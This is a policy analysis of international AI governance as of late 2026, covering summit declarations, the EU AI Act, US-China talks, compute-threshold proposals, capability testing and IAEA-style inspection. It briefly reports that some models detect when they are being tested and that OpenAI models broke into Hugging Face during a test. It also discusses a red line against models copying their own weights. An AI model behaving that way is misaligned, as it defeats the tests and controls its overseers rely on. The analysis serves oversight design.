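The Delhi Declaration of February 2026 came out of the AI Impact Summit, the latest in the series of meetings that began at Bletchley. Eighty-eight states endorsed it, including the United States and China, and it describes its initiatives as voluntary. A year earlier in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the summit's statement. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same text was therefore an achievement, but governments managed it with a text that requires nothing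 of them that another state could check.

A reasonable defence of such texts is that they can lead to further action. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made an unenforceable promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Within two years, California's SB 53 made publishing one a legal duty for large developers. But a voluntary text leads to binding law only where a legislature wants to act on it, as California's did.

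### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the institutes

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 states signed in July 2026. Under the proposal, the organization would help countries develop and use AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The proposal did not include inspections of members' laboratories or limits on their models.

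As with the Council of Europe's convention, the number of signatures doesn't show how many states have ratified or what obligations they have to one another. The organisation's long-term influence may come from standards. A country that builds its public services on common technical standards has a practical reason to keep to them, even without a penalty for leaving. That would matter for trade and for who shapes the technology, but a standard for interoperable software doesn't address the danger from a published model that can attack power grids.

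The network of AI safety institutes is smaller. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU as members. China is not a member. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, and the network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation.

The network can't order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and members can stop taking part without breaking any law. It offers technical competence that few other public bodies have. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, they measured its hacking ability, and other governments could use the result. An agreement that needed somebody to judge dangerous capabilities would probably draw on these institutes. At present, though, they have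 no rule to check models against.

### The September call and the White House accord

Two texts from September 2026 take opposite approaches to membership. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" covers the models that carry the largest risks, but neither the United States nor China signed it. It places no duty on these two governments, which have authority over the leading developers. Its signatories can still press them, coordinate their own positions or decide what to allow in their own markets. The EU can do more through the AI Act than through the call.

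Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is a voluntary domestic commitment, so no foreign government is party to it or can invoke it, and it includes no Chinese developer.

Unlike most of the international texts, the accord has an outside auditor examine what a company has done. The audit's usefulness depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and whether anyone publishes the findings. If an auditor found that a company had skipped its own tests, the accord would give the government no penalty to impose. It also would not help a neighbouring country whose electricity had failed.

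### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The two countries have the leading developers, so their views on global rules largely determine what an agreement could contain. The American administration objects to international bodies with authority over AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official said Washington would press members of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, not to establish new oversight bodies. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

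Trump has been more open to dealing with China directly. Before the two presidents met in Washington in September, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi Jinping, by contrast, publicly called for AI to remain under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported from AFP. By 20 November Trump was announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from NPR, notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

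The United States can, without contradiction, oppose a world body in which many states have a vote and still accept a bargain with its one serious rival, particularly if it expects to keep its lead. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that what the presidents agreed on military AI did not affect the competition, and that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

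China presents itself as the supporter of broad institutions. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about a supply-chain declaration the United States and nine partners had just signed, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. This position fits with China's founding of an organisation in Shanghai that is open to any state. It also suits China's interests, since the United States uses exclusive groupings to keep advanced chips away from it. Beijing has been diplomatic about terminology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

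Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also cites his explanation that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Talks about accidents and military control still continued in November, but by the end of that month they had not produced a published text with duties in it.

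### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The most specific outcome on AI reported so far is an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions.

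The evidence for that claim is Bessent's statement in a CNBC interview the next day, which the news reports repeat. The Straits Times published the Reuters account as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding.

The official Chinese account is broader. According to a report from the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because a general call for human control is not a rule about military operations. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that the Chinese government's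 summary of the meeting recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published a summary. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

An earlier understanding between the same two countries is better documented. After President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House's readout recorded that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not a treaty either, but diplomats can quote it, and an official who wants to depart from it must explain why. An unwritten understanding known from one minister's interview is much harder to quote or to hold officials to.

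Bessent's wording also leaves the scope open. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first version clearly covers a small drone strike. "Involved" is even vaguer. If an officer takes ten seconds to approve a system's list of 200 targets, a human was involved, but it is doubtful that the officer decided anything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

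A designer does best to treat the understanding as evidence that the American side at least wants to be seen to have agreed on this subject. A negotiator could build on it by proposing a joint written sentence, then a definition of "major" and a list of decisions that a named officer must take. Until such a text exists, a state accused of a breach could truthfully say it had never published a commitment.

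### What to expect from the G20

G20 ministers met in North Carolina in early September and agreed on principles for emerging technologies, according to the host government's official notice, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) summarises the principles as supporting policies meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth.

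The G20 leaders' summit is on 14 and 15 December 2026 in Miami, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), so there was no outcome to assess at the end of November. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American presidency has cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and placed AI under innovation. Trade may take up much of the drafting. A Russian agency report, Осколкова's *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (2026), states that members disagree over American proposals on world trade rules and will hold final talks on the declaration on 11 and 12 December. When the text appears, a designer should check it for any sentence on oversight bodies, since Washington wanted members to agree not to create them. G20 declarations are not binding, but one that discouraged new institutions would make them politically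 harder to propose.

### The answers side by side

The table gives the position in late November 2026, except that the Council of Europe's ratifications are as of September.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What members must do | Binding? | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, including the US and EU but not China; only the EU had ratified | Keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | On parties, once in force | Conference of the Parties, using members' reports | Discussion; no sanctions |
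| EU AI Act | EU states; any provider selling or releasing models there | Document models; test, secure and report on the riskiest | Yes, as EU law | AI Office | Fines; withdrawal from the EU market |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members; 40 independent experts | Nothing specific | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Delhi Declaration | 88 states, including the US and China | Support voluntary initiatives | No | Nobody | Loss of reputation at most |
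| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Cooperate on development and standards, as China proposed | Depends on ratification and the founding terms | No inspectors in China's proposal | No penalty in China's proposal |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine founding countries and the EU; not China | Share methods and test jointly | No | Members compare results | Nothing |
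| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Signatories other than the US and China | Act on a political appeal | No | Nobody with authority over US or Chinese developers | Loss of reputation at most |
| G20 ministers' principles | G20 members, including the US and China | Favour innovation, investment and growth | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Shenzhen understanding | US and China, by Bessent's account | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | No published text | Nobody | Nothing agreed |
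| White House accord (domestic) | Six companies | Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | The auditor | No legal penalty |

### Which routes to harm they reach

The AI Act does more about open release than about any other route. If a Chinese company publishes a model comparable to the careful developer's and offers it in Europe, the Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risks first. The company may filter its training data better as a result, though a company with no business in Europe may ignore the Act. The network of institutes can warn governments how capable the model is. But none of the arrangements in the table forbids a state's companies from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

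Rivals that keep their weights private are easier to influence, because they usually want customers. The AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. The White House accord adds some outside scrutiny for six companies, five of which develop frontier models, but it covers no foreign competitors. Neither arrangement covers a Chinese developer that serves only its home market.

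The treaty and the Act both exempt defence and national security, where authorised use is most dangerous. These exemptions cover the cyber command in the example. The Shenzhen understanding concerns military decisions directly, but even a strict version of it would not have prevented that attack, because a human commander ordered the operation against the foreign grid. Human control reduces the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it does not stop a person from deliberately using a very capable tool to attack.

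Existing international arrangements contain more promises than duties about harm that crosses borders. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but doesn't require the Office to warn countries outside the EU. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but VOA found that it was not yet operational in mid-November. The UN's bodies and the institutes could help a small country learn about a capability in advance, but neither provides a number to call when a blackout is already spreading.

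Racing is the least covered of the five. The AI Act slows it slightly by holding every developer in one large market to the same rules. China's organisation might spread some benefits of AI more widely, and the G20 principles, if anything, favour speed. None of these limits how fast a developer may advance or how much of the industry it may own. Trump's "joint guardrails" are the only item under discussion between the two leading countries that could set such limits. Until the countries publish terms, a designer can't tell whether the guardrails concern development at all.

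## Deciding what an agreement should restrict

If Trump's "joint guardrails" are ever negotiated, the two governments will have to decide what to limit. A rule can cover the compute used to train a model, the capabilities it shows in tests, particular uses, or the developer's conduct, such as testing models and reporting accidents. A limit on compute might have stopped the careful developer from training its grid-hacking model. A capability rule would apply once the model had passed certain hacking tests, and a ban on attacking power networks would bind whoever used it. A conduct rule could require the developer to warn foreign grid operators about flaws the model had found.

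| The rule attaches to | What someone must observe | What it misses | Routes it addresses best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips, their speed and running time | More efficient training; gains made after training | Racing; rivals |
| Measured capabilities | The model's results on agreed tests | Dangers nobody tested for; abilities the tests failed to bring out | Open release; rivals |
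| Uses | Who used the model, and for what | The spread of the capability to people who ignore the rule | Authorised use |
| Developer conduct | Records, audits and incident reports | Dangerous models built by developers who follow the rules | Harm across borders; careless rivals |

None of the four options does much about concentrated power. A compute limit stops the leading firm from pulling further ahead by using more compute, but the firm keeps its chips, customers and money.

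### The case for counting compute

Proposals for strict international limits usually start with compute, because a regulator can count it before training ends. A developer has to reserve the chips first, and their number and speed determine how fast the training run accumulates compute. At the practical speed given earlier for an H100, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but reaching 10²⁷ would take almost eight years. A company that wants to reach 10²⁷ within ten months needs 100,000 chips, and a regulator can ask about its plans long before the run starts.

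*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In a separate explanation of the draft's limits, MIRI writes that it would ideally restrict capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, adds that tests for known dangers cannot find unknown ones.

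The weakness of limiting training compute is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore calls training compute a very imperfect proxy and advises against using it to decide high-stakes questions directly. A small model trained only on hacking or biology may be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general model. Models can also improve after the main training run, and a limit on training compute doesn't account for those improvements. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites growing evidence that progress from enlarging that run may be stalling and that companies are turning to "reasoning", in which the model does more computation for each answer.

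Distillation is another gap in a compute limit, because a student model trained on a teacher's outputs needs little compute of its own. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay by Anthony Aguirre, address this by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Suppose a company spends 10²³ FLOP distilling a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ to train. The student then counts as 5.01 × 10²⁵ and exceeds a limit of 10²⁵, although the distillation itself used only 1% of that limit. But the rule works only if the company discloses whose outputs it used and somebody knows how much compute the teacher's training took. The firms that US agencies accuse of distilling American models would have good reason not to disclose their sources.

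How much these gaps matter depends on what the threshold triggers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses thresholds that trigger legal duties such as reporting and evaluation, which is how the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. If a harmless model exceeds such a threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing. If exceeding it triggers a ban, nobody may train that model at all, while a dangerous model below the threshold remains legal.

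### What the published limits would have stopped

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the main proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues set their threshold at 10²⁵. Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, both put the ban at 10²⁷, with lighter requirements starting at 10²⁵.

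The next table applies these limits to four models. The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, come from Scher and colleagues. Those for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are rough outside estimates, since neither developer has published a total.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times over | Allowed | Allowed |
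| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times over | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times over | 2 times over | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times over | 50 times over | Allowed, at half the limit |

The lowest limit would have stopped all four, including GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. It would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. MIRI doesn't claim that current frontier models are dangerous in the sense it fears. It chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP would train a better model than it does today. MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would give up a huge amount of value, which is the main argument against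 the proposal for anyone who doubts that dangerous models are near.

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the 10²⁵ figure as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny if a developer crossed it. Read that way, the figure is close to what the AI Act already does and may not be a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten do classify it as a ban, though, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

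A limit of 10²⁷ would have stopped none of the four, though it may not stay that permissive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run twice the size of Grok 4's would follow about five months later, so the limit would have begun to block the largest runs around the end of 2025. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre adds a second cap on how fast a system may compute while it runs, set at 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 250,000 H100s at the practical speed used above. This cap partly covers the gains from reasoning that a training limit misses.

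### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If a capability needs F operations today and efficiency improves by a factor r each year, it will need F ÷ rᵗ after t years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years if efficiency improves threefold each year (10²⁶ ÷ 9), or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if it improves sixfold (10²⁶ ÷ 36). A limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would block the capability now but permit it in two years at either rate.

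Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study. The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper that developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper first measures how much capability extra compute adds, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe was the same and only the compute differed. On average, multiplying compute by 2.7 added 0.168 points on the paper's capability scale. Over the same years, the best models gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. A developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)) to get that yearly gain from compute alone.

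That answer depends heavily on the model family used. The first two families give gains of about five and four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twenty, and the full range runs from one (no improvement) to fifty. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. It also finds that the gain could be as little as 20 times at very small scales. Spread evenly over ten years, the two larger totals come to 2.3 and 2.7 times a year. The safety report gives two to six times a year.

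The same formula gives how often a limit needs revising. A limit set at 1/m of what the capability requires today lasts ln m ÷ ln r years, after which the capability can be achieved without exceeding it.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after two years (10²⁶ today) | A limit 2 times lower lasts | A limit 10 times lower lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 months | 25 months |
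| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 15 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3 months | 9 months |

Revising the limit also takes time. Suppose the parties review it every year and each change takes six months to come into effect. Just before a new limit applies, the old one is based on evidence that is 18 months old, so it needs a margin of r^1.5. That is about 5 at a threefold gain, 15 at sixfold and 90 at twentyfold. For the capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP, a designer who accepts the sixfold estimate should therefore start near 7 × 10²⁴, well below GPT-4. The twentyfold estimate leads to about 10²⁴, which is Scher and colleagues' limit. Yearly reviews would require roughly that limit if efficiency is improving as fast as the Llama 3.1 figures imply, even though it looks extreme beside current models.

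Reviewing an agreement's numerical limits much less often than once a year would be too slow, as would requiring every parliament to ratify each new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel, and point out that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a new law. Aguirre would let an international agency lower or raise the cap.

Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design modern language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. An agreement therefore needs a way to trigger an emergency review. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could do this. On simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases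 where the pace had not changed. The method is therefore reliable enough to trigger a review, but not to lower the limit automatically.

Revising the limit stops working over long periods. *A Narrow Path* proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. If superintelligence needed 10²⁷ FLOP today and the threefold yearly trend continued for 20 years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion, to an amount that one H100 could perform in about 12 minutes. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but well before that point the limit would cover ordinary computers, and inspectors would be looking for clusters too small to find. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on compute will not pause AI development, because better algorithms and data will continue to improve models under the cap.

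### Whether tests are good enough for a rule

A capability rule avoids much of this decay. If it forbids publishing any model that can complete a certain attack, it applies however little compute the model took to train. The usual objection is that capability tests are unreliable. Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do, a laboratory task may not resemble the real one, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

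Some of these problems matter less than they seem to, because tests mostly err by understating what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, even if a better-defended network might have stopped it, whereas a failed attempt shows very little. A rule can therefore restrict a model that succeeds but require more evidence before clearing one that fails. Aguirre would make developers of powerful models submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk stays within set bounds. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it would also hold back some harmless models whose developers can't prove they are safe.

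Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, but they would also use tests, in this case broad ones of general ability, to adjust the compute limit. They would lower the limit when a model uses less compute to match an earlier one's results, and add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. Testing a model after training is early enough to prevent harm from open release, which begins when people can download the weights, but it is too late if the model is dangerous inside the laboratory. That possibility is harder to dismiss after July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. An agreement's designers can rely on capability tests if they worry mainly about published hacking models, but they will also want a limit on compute if they worry about models that nobody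 can safely test.

People are also likely to train for any published test. Finke expects companies with money at stake to treat conditions for lifting a limit the same way, working to satisfy the wording whether or not that serves its purpose. Testers can make training for a test harder by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them often, but a state accused of a breach may then ask to see the evidence.

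### Turning a red line into a rule

Some people would rather prohibit certain things outright. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its first signatories, about 200 politicians and scientists including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable international prohibitions by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to implement them. A month before that deadline, the closest the United States and China had come to such an agreement was their unpublished understanding about military decisions.

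The call gives examples of what to restrict but doesn't settle which lines to draw. The examples include lethal autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear warfare, mass surveillance, social scoring, the design of biological weapons, AI that impersonates people, and AI that replicates itself. The list mixes things people do with a system and things a system must never do even if someone asks. The call also leaves open how much surveillance counts as "mass" and what evidence would prove a breach. This openness probably helped it as an appeal, since 200 people who agree that limits should exist might not agree on the wording of a single one, but negotiators would have to settle these questions. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

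The rule "No AI may replicate itself" does not specify whether it covers a model that copied its files but never ran them, or one that replicated because an engineer told it to. A testable version has to specify whom it binds, which acts count, and how many occurrences break it. For example, it could bar a developer from releasing a model if, in any of 3,000 runs of an agreed test, the model copies its weights to a machine it wasn't assigned and starts a working copy there without being told to.

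If a model never crosses a red line in n independent test runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of crossing is below about 3 ÷ n. That limit is 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. A model that passed 3,000 runs could still cross the line a thousand times a day if people run it a million times a day. This assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. An agreement therefore needs monitoring after release, even if its red line is precise.

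Bans on particular uses are harder to check, because the government breaking the rule often holds the evidence. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A company can refuse to sell, but under a treaty the state would have to restrict its own conduct. Still, of the four kinds of rule, only a ban on uses directly covers the cyber command attacking a foreign power grid. Negotiators could make such a ban easier to apply by defining a breach by its effect, such as cutting off civilians' electricity, so that nobody would have to prove an AI system planned the attack.

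### What developers must do

Duties about conduct are the easiest to check one at a time, because an inspector can see whether a test report exists and when an incident notice was filed. They are also the easiest to satisfy on paper, and a developer can meet every one of them and still build a model that others misuse. To discourage carelessness, Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These developers would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. A system that lacks one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary liability. Like the AI Act's fines, liability would have little effect on a developer with no assets that a court can reach.

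The most far-reaching conduct rule is a ban on research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved methods. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that thresholds decay as research continues, so authorities would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to get the same assurance. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But the methods that would undermine a limit often also make useful AI cheaper, so somebody would have to judge individual projects, and those judgements would be much harder to defend than a count of operations. Without a research ban, negotiators should treat a compute limit as a way to gain a few years.

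Aguirre's appendices combine all these approaches in a ladder of risk tiers. A model strong in two of the three properties needs registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before deployment. One strong in all three needs approval before training, and anything above 10²⁷ FLOP is prohibited until the parties agree to lift the cap. An agreement about grid hacking could be much smaller, with a compute threshold to decide who must test, a hacking test to decide which models' weights stay private, and a duty to give foreign grid operators time to make repairs. Two governments that do not trust each other could sign it without agreeing on whether superintelligence is close.

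## Choosing an institution and its members

The small agreement on grid hacking creates three jobs: running the hacking test, ruling that a model has failed it, and passing warnings to foreign grid operators. One organisation could do all three, but each job requires different powers and perhaps different members. A designer who defines the jobs before choosing an institution may find that an existing body can do some of them.

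### From a decision to its effect on a developer

Proposals for international AI bodies draw on six functions: assessing evidence, setting standards, certifying states, inspecting, developing AI jointly and sharing benefits. These functions differ in how many other people must act before a developer feels any effect.

A panel of experts assesses evidence by collecting test results and incident reports, agreeing on a finding and publishing it. A government then decides whether the finding justifies a rule, and only the rule binds the developer. If the panel finds that open models can attack power grids and no government responds, developers can keep publishing those models.

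A technical committee drafts a test, member states adopt it as a standard, and each state then requires developers in its country to pass the test to get a licence. Developers in countries that ignore the standard don't have to pass it.

Certification puts pressure on the regulator instead. An organisation examines a country's laws and how its regulator applies them, then grants or refuses a certificate. Other countries restrict trade with any country that is refused one, so a developer there loses foreign customers or suppliers until its government supervises it properly.

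An inspectorate sends people to a data centre to compare what they find with what the state has declared. The inspectors report to a governing board, and if the board finds a breach, governments decide on a penalty. The developer has to admit the inspectors early in this process, but months may pass before anyone makes it stop the activity.

Joint development moves the work from the company to a single laboratory, for which states pool money, chips and staff. In the stricter proposals, states also refuse a licence to anyone else who wants to build models above a certain level of risk. A developer's staff could join the laboratory, but the company couldn't train such a model itself.

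To share benefits, an organisation collects money, computing time or access to models and passes them to countries that have little. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) mentions a proposed "Windfall Clause", under which companies would promise in advance to give away all profits above a level such as 1% of world economic output. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so at 1% a developer would pay nothing until its yearly profit passed about $1 trillion.

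The grid agreement needs a technical committee for the test, national licensing to keep dangerous model weights private, and a list of contacts for warnings. It may need inspectors if the parties don't believe each other's figures on compute. It doesn't need a joint laboratory, and including one would give negotiators more to disagree about.

### How older regimes decide, and where they failed

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. The arrangements cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of arms and sensitive goods.

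| Regime | What it requires of states | Who decides | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Admit inspectors, who check for secret nuclear weapons work | A 35-member Board, which can refer cases to the UN Security Council | An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
| START treaties | The US and Russia limit long-range nuclear weapons, exchange data and admit inspectors | A joint commission, by consensus | By January 2023 the commission had not met since October 2021 |
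| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Destroy chemical weapons and admit inspectors | A 41-member Executive Council, usually by two-thirds | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Agree on lists of goods to control; each state licenses its own exporters | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Give up biological weapons and report on themselves | Conferences of members; no inspectorate | The Soviet Union hid a programme with over 50,000 staff until defectors revealed it |

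Consensus gets harder as membership grows. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of blocking any update, independently of the others. Two members would pass 90% of updates, ten would pass 60%, and forty, roughly the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, would pass 13%. If an agreement with ten members had to revise its compute limit every year, it would pass three revisions in a row only about one time in five. Real members don't block at random, and a state is most likely to object when the update is aimed at it. Wassenaar's members can't expel Russia, because expulsion would also need consensus.

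The OPCW's rule for challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another of cheating, is better designed. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. If all 41 members voted, the accused state would need 31 of them to vote against the inspection. If starting an inspection required a simple majority, 21 votes against would be enough to block it. Negotiators who expect a deadlock can therefore decide in advance what happens if members can't agree.

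The IAEA balances powerful countries against the rest. Thirteen seats on its Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 members, taking geography into account. A director general needs two-thirds of the Board's votes (24) and the approval of the full membership, so neither the 13 nor the 22 can choose one alone.

Voting rules did less to solve the problem of penalties. Inspectors established that Syria was in breach, and the OPCW suspended its rights in the organisation in 2021. But stronger measures depended on the Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

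### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual route to such an agency. Governments would begin with tests of frontier models, build up the existing network of safety institutes and develop safeguards through the AI summits. An International AI Agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

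An inspectorate looks practical because it would have few places to visit. Belfield argues that frontier AI needs so much compute that international governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. That would change if more efficient training let developers use smaller sites.

The main weakness of this design is enforcement. If inspectors found that an American developer had exceeded the agreed compute limit, the board would refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any penalty. China could do the same for a Chinese developer. The agency would be weakest against the two countries whose developers matter most, although publishing its findings would still embarrass them and warn everyone else.

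The nuclear comparison also fails on a more basic point, which is who gets inspected. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't building them, under a treaty that lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep theirs. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries leading in AI, and they would be accepting intrusions that the nuclear powers largely avoided.

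Inspection is harder still because frontier models belong to private companies, whose value rests partly on secrets an inspector might see. Wasil and colleagues report that worries about proprietary information contributed to the United States rejecting a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001. The OPCW is a closer precedent than the IAEA because it deals with a large private industry. Each member must set up a national authority and pass laws to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and these laws extend the convention's duties to chemical companies.

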